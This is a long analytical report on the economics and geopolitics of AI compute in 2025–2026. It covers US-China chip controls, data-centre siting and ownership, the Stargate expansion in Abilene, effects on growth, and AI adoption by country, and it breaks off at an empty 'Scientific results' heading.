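Electricity is the layer where China is clearly ahead. China generated a third as much as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. In the United States, a new power source took five years on average to connect to the grid in 2023, compared with less than two between 2000 and 2007, and buyers of large transformers wait more than two years. Many data center developers have therefore installed gas turbines on their own sites, which can save a year or more. xAI's Colossus uses about 460 megawatts of them. Phillips-Robins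 and colleagues think that without on-site turbines, American projects would take about as long as German ones. The wait for turbines is growing, because GE Vernova, one of the main makers, has sold its output through 2028.

Heffernan believes that energy will decide the contest, and cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. But by his own estimate, all the chips Huawei has made since 2025 can use at most a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026, so for now a shortage of chips seems to limit China more than energy does. China's spare electricity would matter a great deal if it solved its chip manufacturing problem while American projects were still waiting for power.

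### American chip controls since January 2025

In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped the Biden rule limiting chip exports worldwide and instead bargained over particular chips. It first tightened controls on the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, then let sales resume under a deal in which Nvidia and AMD would pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold there, as CEIC's *China-US chip trade amid Nvidia's Trump deal* describes. During the interruption, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI compute, at least on paper.

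In January 2026 a new rule allowed companies to apply to sell China AMD's MI325X and Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Officials would judge each application individually instead of starting from a presumption of refusal. Exporters had to show that the sales did not come at the expense of American buyers and let independent laboratories in the United States test the chips. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 chips out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. The buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military.

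An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100 but more memory, so the approved chips would have nearly doubled the stock that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Few seem to have arrived. Nvidia describes its shipments as limited and said in November that they had stopped. Chinese regulators also limited demand by telling state-funded data-centre projects to use only domestic AI chips, Heffernan reports. The Japanese government made a similar choice in the 1960s, when it accepted slower computers to build a rival to IBM.

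The Council on Foreign Relations argued against the exports because three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress added that the United States loses more than China gains from each H200 it exports, because the same factory capacity could make a newer, faster chip for an American customer. That argument holds only while factories are full, as they were in 2026. On the other side, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein joked to The Economist that American sanctions had done more for China's chip industry than the Chinese government had. This is partly true, since the controls gave Chinese designers a nearly protected home market, but they also denied those designers the machines and memory they needed to supply it.

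Officials paid much less attention to renting chips until November 2026. Chinese companies had used Nvidia's chips remotely through Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth. Huang resigned as head of Nvidia amid a scandal over his ties to Megaspeed's chief executive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had held up restrictions on Megaspeed for months (Associated Press, *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). The administration blocked China's remote access to the latest chips the following week.

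PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Bessent then said the proper restrictions were in place. Nine days later President Trump's adviser Kevin Hassett said that policy "has to be tightened up" if Nvidia's latest chips had reached China, but Voltgrid News' *Hassett on NVIDIA Chips for China* (2026) notes that he announced no rule. If the block on remote access works, and the Institute for Progress is right about rentals, China could lose more than a fifth of its compute even if no chips are removed from the country.

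### Where companies choose to build

Governments that want chips on their own soil have to persuade companies to put them there. To estimate what would persuade them, Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data centre over twelve years in each of ten countries in the Carnegie paper. The model covers construction, equipment, electricity, staff, taxes, expected revenue and the time until the chips are running. In the model, an American site is worth about $10 billion over its life. The table shows the loss from each of several changes.

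| Change to a 100-megawatt American site | Loss in lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | about $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | $172 million |
| Cost of on-site turbines doubles | $168 million |
| Companies can no longer deduct equipment costs at once | $61 million |

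At full capacity the site earns nearly $200 million a month. A year's delay costs the owner much less than a year's revenue, because the owner still earns the money later and can also put off buying the chips. The cost is probably higher for a company that develops its own models, because it also falls behind its competitors.

The UAE ranks first because its projects take about 22 months and officials can order state-owned utilities to give them priority. The United States is second, 3.5 percent behind. Finland and Canada come next, India is fifth and Germany is last. The order depends on construction speed. An American site that took nine months less would beat the Emirati one, while one that took a year longer would fall to fifth. India would rise to second if it built a year faster. These results do not account for the war between the United States and Iran, which disrupted Emirati ports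 and raised insurance costs. With a year's delay and higher costs, the UAE falls to sixth.

The finding about time is more informative than the ranking. Raising revenue by 5 percent adds 8.5 percent to a site's value, more than twice the UAE's advantage over the United States, so a modest error in forecasting demand matters more than the choice between the two countries. The timelines leave out much of the early work on land and permits, which companies rarely disclose. The model also assumes that the company can get the chips, which in the UAE depends on American export licences.

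### What hosting gives a state

A state with data centres on its territory can tax them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think this may matter more if AI moves income from workers to companies, since a country that only imports AI would lose tax revenue with nothing to replace it. The state can also keep sensitive government work on local machines and require companies to keep certain data within its borders. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also expect hosting to attract researchers and give a country a say in international rules on AI, though these two benefits are more speculative. The UAE has attracted investment, but most of the people who set the direction of AI research still work where the leading developers are.

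Owning chips has its clearest advantage over renting them when relations between countries break down. Chips in a domestic data centre keep working after their supplier stops selling, though they fall behind within a few years. An American embargo would not immediately shrink the Horinger site, but China's access to rented chips depends on other governments.

Hosting chips does not give a state control over the models that run on them. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 within days of its release, because someone had found a way round its safeguards. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research firm Rhodium Group, notes that the shutdown affected all users. A German or Japanese customer would have lost access whether the model ran in Frankfurt, Tokyo or Texas. Open-weight models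 come closer to solving this problem, because nobody can revoke a copy that runs on the user's own machines. A state that hosts enough chips can keep running one through a dispute if it accepts a model some months behind the best.

Europe 2031 expects foreign governments to hesitate before restricting a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. No country hosting compute has yet tested this. The Netherlands has a stronger position because of ASML, even though it hosts little compute. But the Dutch government used that position mainly to restrict sales to China at American urging, so holding an indispensable input did not free it from pressure.

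### Are these the right layers?

Goujon and colleagues think American strategy focuses on chips, cloud services and models because the United States is strong in all three. They divide AI into eight layers and compare China with the G7+, their term for the G7 countries, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

| Layer | Who leads |
|---|---|
| Critical raw materials, magnets and batteries | China, by far |
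| Energy | China |
| Semiconductors | G7+, by far |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+, by far |
| AI models | About equal |
| Networks and undersea cables | G7+, slightly |
| Connected devices | China, by far |
| Applications and services | G7+, by far |

Goujon and colleagues argue that the lower layers will matter more as AI moves into robots, vehicles and factories. China could then stop its rivals' manufacturing by withholding magnets or batteries, while selling cheap models and devices to countries that are building up industry. Its government aims for AI agents and devices to reach 70 percent of the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, though Goujon and colleagues call these targets vague. Their argument is close to Ding's diffusion theory, but adds factories and wireless networks to its emphasis on engineers. They also see a weakness in China's position, because its industries need foreign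 markets and the G7+ countries could agree on security standards that kept Chinese equipment out.

The grouping makes the United States look stronger than it is alone. Without Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, the semiconductor layer would not belong to the American side "by far", and the report's main recommendation is a coalition with those countries. The list also doesn't account for how much each layer matters, or when. Magnets, for example, are essential to a robot but do little to limit a data centre. Qian thinks that many supposed Chinese advantages are irrelevant to the most capable models, and that people who cite them mistake resources for useful capabilities. She and Goujon's team are partly discussing different contests, one over the best model and the other over its use in industry.

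*Voltcraft*, a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, treats AI as an industrial competition over who can make computing equipment and install it around the world. Fedasiuk, who explained the report on the podcast Faster, Please!, estimates that the United States makes about 20 times as much compute as China, but that by 2028 the ratio could fall to eight and China could meet a third of its own demand. He fears that China would then subsidise AI chip exports, as he says it did with solar panels, steel and electric cars, until competitors gave up. A country that buys Chinese chips would train its developers on them, and might go on to adopt Chinese models.

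He wants the United States to sell to selected partners in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Japan while China has little to offer them. Ideally, American companies would run the data centres there and reserve some capacity for American users. He accepts that this could mean supplying Singapore before customers in Iowa.

Fedasiuk's forecast points in the opposite direction from Epoch AI's, in which Huawei falls further behind Nvidia by 2028. He compares whole national industries and says his ratio depends on whether one counts chips, power or performance, while Epoch AI compares two companies by performance and assumes that Huawei gets no foreign memory. The assumption about memory is probably the most important difference. If China can make or smuggle enough memory, American companies have about three years before they face a serious competitor abroad. Otherwise they have longer, and there is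 less reason to make American buyers wait.

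## Infrastructure owners and model developers, 2025–2026

National totals do not show which companies decide how the chips are used. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, but most of these owners did not make the best-known models. If power has passed from model developers to infrastructure owners, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia should be able to set terms for OpenAI and Anthropic, and should earn safer profits than those two companies.

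### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, largely because it designs its own TPUs. Meta had roughly a tenth, more than OpenAI rented in total.

These companies don't publish lists of their chips, so Epoch AI estimates their holdings from the sellers' accounts. It divides Nvidia's revenue by typical prices to estimate the number of chips sold. Nvidia has repeatedly said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI takes financial analysts' estimates of how that half divides and adjusts them to fit Nvidia's statements and each buyer's capital spending. Analysts put Meta at about 11 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. Keeping that share for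 2025 would have meant that Nvidia's chips were a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was investing heavily in AI, so Epoch AI raised it to about 13 percent. It puts Microsoft at 21 percent, Amazon and Google at about 9 each, and Oracle at 7 or 8. It then adds the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Because many inputs are uncertain, it repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from plausible ranges and reports the median.

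Epoch AI's method has weaknesses. It counts a chip when the seller records the revenue, which can be months before the chip runs, and it credits some jointly owned data centres to the technology company alone. The larger problem is that people misread the rise from 63 to 71 percent as a loss by OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already renting nearly all their compute. The five gained share from other owners, such as smaller cloud companies and Chinese firms. That trend may not last, because Nvidia said that customers outside the five led its growth in the quarter to January 2026.

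Nvidia has profited most. In the financial year to January 2026 it took in about $216 billion and kept about $120 billion, or 56%, as profit. At the height of the personal-computer boom, Microsoft kept 41% and Intel 31%. But Intel sold to dozens of computer makers that made no chips, whereas Nvidia gets half its data-centre revenue from five companies. Two of them, Google and Amazon, make rival chips in large numbers. Nvidia's software, CUDA, keeps most customers from leaving, but the largest developers can afford to write their own. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports that Anthropic has built a system that spreads its work across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, partly to depend less on any one supplier.

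### Who uses it

Epoch AI has estimated chip use separately from chip ownership. The table gives its figures for December 2025, from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which SpaceX now owns. CoreWeave is a smaller cloud company that specialises in AI.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
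| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The OpenAI figure is one of the firmer ones, because OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from this capacity and found that it roughly matched OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. The ranges for Google and Meta are so wide because neither company discloses how it divides its chips between its AI laboratories and the rest of its business.

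The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. By then chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running, so the five developers used a little under two-fifths of the compute in operation. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It did not try to account for all the remaining compute, some of which probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

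This finding partly contradicts the claim that owners now have the advantage over developers. OpenAI and Anthropic led the industry with 15 to 20 percent of the world's working compute, nearly all of it rented, while Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented and was still spending heavily to catch up. Owning many chips evidently does not produce a leading model. But owners have other uses for their chips. Meta's recommendation systems make money whether or not its chatbot succeeds, so an owner could probably manage without any one developer more easily than a developer could manage without its cloud provider.

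The two leading developers may soon use much more. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. If two developers began with a fifth of the world's compute and kept growing faster at that rate, their share after t years would be:

share = 20% × (4/3)^t

That gives 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that such growth can continue. Once the two were using most of the world's chips, they could grow only as fast as factories made new ones, and chipmakers would have more bargaining power.

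Google both builds infrastructure and develops models. About half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic, and DeepMind probably uses less than half of the total. Google also has an option to buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, so unlike OpenAI, it earns something if a rival's model wins. Google owns more compute than any other company but has still been short of it. Heffernan, in *SpaceX*, reports that Google agreed in June 2026 to rent about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month. Google's chips had not put it clearly ahead in models either, since Epoch AI judged in May that DeepMind trailed OpenAI and Anthropic in coding agents.

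### How developers rent, and what they earn

Anthropic has published the terms of its leases because it planned to sell shares to the public. It must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. If it spends less, it must pay the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to lend it up to $15 billion more as it reaches set amounts of computing capacity. In the first half of 2026, 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to its models in their clouds.

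This heavy dependence has not given the cloud companies formal control. The terms cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent and give it no votes or board seat. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners are the main holders of a class of non-voting shares, and a single share held by the founders carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters.

Anthropic has also been looking for alternatives to its largest suppliers. Between May and October 2026 it signed agreements worth up to $120.5 billion to use SpaceX's Nvidia chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes its plan to set up its own data centres, in which partners will provide the land, power and staff and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity. The stated purpose is to rely less on companies that compete with it. Broadcom may finance up to $42 billion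 of the cost, in which case Anthropic would still owe money to a hardware company, although not one that sells a competing model.

The best evidence that model developers have bargaining power is their sales. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. It spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, but only $2.38 billion of that went on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The rest paid for training, research, internal use and free access. Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, up from 40 cents in early 2025. A developer would struggle to raise that ratio fivefold if infrastructure owners held all the bargaining power. But part of the gain may be temporary. Anthropic said that demand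 had consistently exceeded its available compute, and it expects margins to narrow when hardware it has already ordered arrives ahead of the sales meant to pay for it.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. In the third quarter of 2026 it lost $10.9 billion from operations on revenue of $10 billion, while Anthropic lost $567 million on $17 billion (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, some $20 billion less than earlier reports had put it (Mills, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). The company expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027 (Reuters, *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*, 2026).

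Both companies have promised to pay for compute years before they know what their sales will be. Anthropic's commitments came to $900.9 billion by the autumn of 2026, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Its annualised revenue at the end of October was $81 billion. At that rate, the payments due would take most of a year's sales. Its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If demand slowed, Anthropic would bear the loss because it would still be bound by its contracts with the cloud companies.

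The builders carry risk too, because a developer that owes a cloud company tens of billions of dollars a year could fail and leave its contract unpaid. Oracle, which borrowed to build for OpenAI, is the most exposed, and the plan for its largest OpenAI project has already changed once.

### Stargate in Abilene

On 21 January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate at the White House, with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank beside him. The companies planned to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years and to build 10 gigawatts of capacity. The funding was to be private, and according to the magazine Palladium the White House provided only a venue for the announcement.

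The first site was in Abilene, in west Texas, on land where developers had first planned to mine cryptocurrency. Crusoe built the data centre, Oracle ran it, and OpenAI used it. Crusoe finished the first two buildings, of 100 megawatts each, in less than a year and began six more, which would bring the site to 1.2 gigawatts. In September 2025 the companies announced a possible expansion of another 600 megawatts nearby.

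On 6 March 2026 Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that the two companies had dropped the expansion of their data center in Abilene, Texas, after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Reuters found its own source the same day, and its *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan* (Babu and Singh, 2026) reported that OpenAI would get the capacity at another campus and that a separate plan for 4.5 gigawatts was still on track. Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect", but its statement didn't address the expansion lease. OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, Sachin Katti, then said publicly that the company had considered expanding at Abilene but chose other sites.

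Three weeks later Microsoft took the expansion site, as O'Brien (2026) confirmed for the Associated Press in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*. Microsoft had once been OpenAI's only cloud provider and still owned about 27 percent of the company. Crusoe (2026) announced two more buildings for Microsoft and a 900-megawatt power plant, which would bring the site to about 2.1 gigawatts. The first of the new buildings was due to start up in mid-2027. Meta had considered the site earlier. According to Bloomberg, Nvidia had helped arrange Meta's talks so that its own chips, rather than AMD's, would go into the buildings.

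Reporters and analysts have explained OpenAI's decision in different ways. Gardizy, in *The Real Reason OpenAI Walked Away From an Oracle Stargate Expansion*, reported that OpenAI had declined the extra space several weeks before the news broke. Her publication, The Information, found that the site would not have power for about a year. *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*, in Tom's Hardware, explains that Nvidia would by then be selling its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, so OpenAI would have been committing itself to older ones. Palladium blames a change in OpenAI's forecasts of its own cash flow and a deal that depended on one young, unprofitable customer. Both explanations could be true. OpenAI still wanted compute, but at a different place and time. In August it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI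 leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

The original campus went ahead. Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had received six of the eight buildings, according to Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026). In November, Oracle said the campus was nearly complete and that OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model there, CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise* reports. OpenAI gave up an option on more space, which someone else took almost at once, so the popular story that Stargate collapsed at Abilene is wrong.

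OpenAI could refuse an expansion because other builders wanted its business, and Crusoe could replace OpenAI within weeks because power and land ready for a data centre are scarce. Oracle, which was between the two companies, had more than $100 billion of debt by March and was spending more cash than it took in. It raised another $20 billion in November. Builders without a committed customer have much less bargaining power. Crusoe paused a project in Wyoming after it failed to win Google and other customers, according to Collins (2026), in *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan*.

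### Why chips are not like railways

OpenAI's reluctance to commit to older chips points to a weakness in comparing data centres with earlier infrastructure. A railway line or power station can earn money for decades. A data centre's land, building and grid connection also last a long time, but its chips, which cost much more, lose their value quickly. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, distinguishes a chip's physical life from its economic life. A chip may still work perfectly after five years, but by then a newer one does the same job with less electricity and space, so customers will pay little for the old one.

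Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. If the price of a given amount of computing falls in step, a chip's earning power after n years, as a share of what it earned when new, is:

1 / 1.3ⁿ

That is 46 percent after three years and 27 percent after five, before counting electricity. Where a site's power supply is fixed, the owner may replace chips sooner, because each old chip uses power that a better one could use.

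A shortage of computing can slow this decline. In 2026 the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 percent, although the formula implies that it should have fallen. Anthropic is renting all of SpaceX's first Colossus data centre until May 2029. Most of the chips there are H100s and H200s, which will be about five years old when the lease ends. Owners of old chips benefit while computing is scarce, but the scarcity may not last.

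The speed at which chips lose value matters most if the boom ends badly. Cable left idle by the fibre-optic overbuild was still useful years later, but idle chips would lose most of their value in the same time, leaving buyers with mainly buildings and power connections. Palladium suggests separate financing, with long loans for the buildings and much faster repayment for the chips, but no standard contract for this exists yet.

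Infrastructure owners have to buy new chips every few years to keep their lead, increasingly with money from the developers who rent the chips. A railway company could stop building and keep earning from its existing track, but a cloud company that stopped buying chips would soon have little that leading developers wanted.

### Whether governments outrank both

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered limits on foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, including Fable 5. The order led Anthropic to withdraw them, but it disabled them for everyone, not only foreign users. They became available again on 1 July. The order showed that a government could overrule a developer without acting against a data centre. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security,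 argues that the government now in effect licenses leading models.

The order also stopped Amazon, Google and Microsoft from selling the withdrawn models for 19 days, even though they had the chips, buildings and customers, and nearly half of Anthropic's revenue was coming through their clouds. During that time, the right to run the models mattered more than owning the hardware. The order did Anthropic no visible lasting harm. Revenue in the third quarter, which began the day the models returned, was 47 percent higher than in the second, although nobody can say what it would have been without the interruption.

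Governments have similar power over builders. Kern reports that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas in effect froze new grid connections for data centres in August 2026, and in September told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for them. Companies had by then requested 474 gigawatts from the Texas grid, more than five times its record supply, though the state's regulator expects that much of this will never be built. A federal official can likewise block chip exports by refusing a licence.

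Governments can stop a project more easily than they can make one happen. President Trump announced Stargate, but he did not decide where OpenAI would expand, and Oracle had to raise the money itself. Governments that want the investment also find it hard to keep blocking projects. Within days of Abbott's September letter, the Texas agency sent out preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant to supply data centres, according to a report that Kern cites. It resumed normal permit reviews on 16 November, more than three weeks before the audit behind the freeze was due, and its first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project.

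## What compute has added to growth and science, 2025–2026

Building data centres and using AI are separate sources of growth, because a country can install many chips that mostly serve foreign customers, or use AI heavily through chips abroad. In the American figures, which are the most detailed, construction has so far had a small effect on output, and the effect of using AI is too small for economists to measure confidently.

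### Building the data centres

Some economists calculated that spending on AI had produced half or more of American growth in 2025, and one estimate reached 92 percent. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) describes how others then revised the figure down. Goldman Sachs concluded that the investment had made "basically zero" difference to growth that year. The disagreement is mostly about imports, which national accounts subtract:

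GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

GDP measures what a country produces, so imported equipment does not add to it. If an American company spends $100 on a data centre and $75 of that pays for equipment from Asia, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $75, and American GDP rises by only $25.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated the boom's effect on the American economy using FRB/US, a model that the Federal Reserve's staff use for forecasting. American companies were spending about 2.5 percent of GDP a year on data centres, computers and communications equipment. Furman counted only the spending above the 2015–2022 trend. This excess began to grow in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75 percent of it went on imports, with about 90 percent for computers but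 only 10 percent for construction. In the model, GDP was 0.3 percent higher than without the boom, and unemployment was 0.1 percentage points lower.

Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer, since a quarter of 1.3 percent is about 0.3 percent. In the model, people who earn money from the boom also spend more, while higher interest rates hold back other borrowers, and these effects seem to roughly cancel out. Spread over the two and a quarter years since mid-2024, 0.3 percent is little more than a tenth of a percentage point of growth a year.

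Rising share prices have added as much to GDP as construction has. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out, and shareholders who feel richer spend more. With this effect included, Furman's estimate rises to 0.6 percent of GDP. If the construction spending and the share gains both disappeared, the model predicts that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. Furman stresses that this is one model and that it leaves out any productivity gains from AI.

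Other private investment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, and spending on factory construction dropped by 22 percent in a year. That is a poor sign for a repeat of the 1920s, when American companies got the full benefit of electric motors by building new plants.

The equipment that America buys from Taiwan and South Korea counts as exports for them and adds to their GDP. During the construction boom, a country's output therefore gains more from making the equipment than from hosting it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, finds that demand from data centres has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other goods enough to raise overall American inflation.

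### Using AI at work

American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates vary widely, and the official second-quarter figure had just been revised from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. Over a full year, output per hour rose 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019.

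Growth has been faster in this business cycle than in the previous one, but growth in the latest year was no faster than the average since 2019. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI and that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far. Their analysis dates mostly from June 2026.

Others think the gain has started. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported a Stanford economist's view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that companies were entering a "harvest phase". The figures since then don't show a further acceleration. This weakens his case but doesn't refute it, because ordinary fluctuations could still be hiding a real gain.

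Surveys show that AI use is wide but mostly shallow. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, including more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 percent of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as in its previous survey, even though more companies are using AI.

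Profit is an imperfect measure of national benefit. If every company in an industry saves money with AI and competition forces them all to cut prices, customers gain and profits stay the same, much as passengers and shippers took most of the benefit of Britain's railways. Those savings should still raise measured productivity, but so far the effect is hard to find in the statistics.

### Adoption in countries with few chips

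Microsoft publishes the most widely used comparison of AI use by country, which measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. The table combines figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with second-quarter figures from Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %*. The Chinese figure is from Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*.

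| Share of working-age people using AI | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| Ireland | 44.6% | 48.4% | 49.9% |
| France | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Germany | 28.6% | 31.1% | 32.3% |
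| China | – | 16.4% | – |
| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The United States has about 72 percent of the world's AI chips and 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Yet it ranks 21st in the use of AI. All countries other than the United States and China share 18 percent of the chips, but between the second half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, use grew by 5.6 points in France and almost 10 in South Korea, compared with 4.7 in the United States. The UAE already led the ranking in early 2025, when it had not built most of the huge data centres it is planning.

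South Korea is the clearest case of a country that adopted AI quickly without a major cluster of its own. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the rise in use to government policy, a craze for AI-generated pictures and, most convincingly, improvements in the models' Korean. On the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 16th percentile, GPT-4o at the 75th and GPT-5 at the 100th. Koreans started using AI when OpenAI, an American company, improved models that ran on American-owned chips, and South Korea became ChatGPT's second-largest market for subscriptions.

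Income and the type of work people do seem to matter more than chips in how much a country uses AI. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that use of Anthropic's Claude rose strongly with a country's income, and that Singapore used it 4.6 times as much as expected for its population. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) estimated how much of each country's work AI could affect, and these estimates predicted usage in data from three AI companies. In *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, the World Bank lists weak electricity supply, skills and management among the obstacles for poorer countries, and expects them to gain most from small, cheap models adapted to local languages.

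These comparisons have serious weaknesses. Microsoft counts anyone who visited one of 19 AI tools even once, so a student who asked a single question counts as much as a programmer who runs AI agents all day. It relies on data from its own products, and that data is thin in China, where official statistics put use much higher. According to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, the next edition will cover more services, which should raise China's figure in particular. Where Microsoft lacks data for a country, it uses the regional average, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

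According to Világgazdaság's *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026), Microsoft also warns that high adoption does not show how much a country gains. The gains may come mainly from heavy users, who need far more compute, and Americans could lead in heavy use while trailing in the number of users. But even heavy users don't need chips in their own country. On this evidence, holding compute is less closely linked to using AI than the claim about national power requires.

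Defenders of that claim reply that a country that rents its AI can lose access to it, as Anthropic's customers lost access to its best models for 19 days in June 2026. Providers can also raise prices, though for now that would do little damage. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined sales were running at about $131 billion a year, roughly 0.1 percent of world output. If both doubled their prices and customers bought as much as before, those customers would pay an extra 0.1 percent of world output.

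A cut-off would be worse, because customers would lose the full value of the service, which is more than they pay for it. The loss would also grow as companies rebuilt their work around AI. Open-weight models limit the damage, and DeepSeek's are already popular in Russia, Iran, Cuba and much of Africa. The reply therefore gives a country good reason to secure some compute for emergencies, but it doesn't show that owning more brings faster growth in normal times.

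### Scientific results

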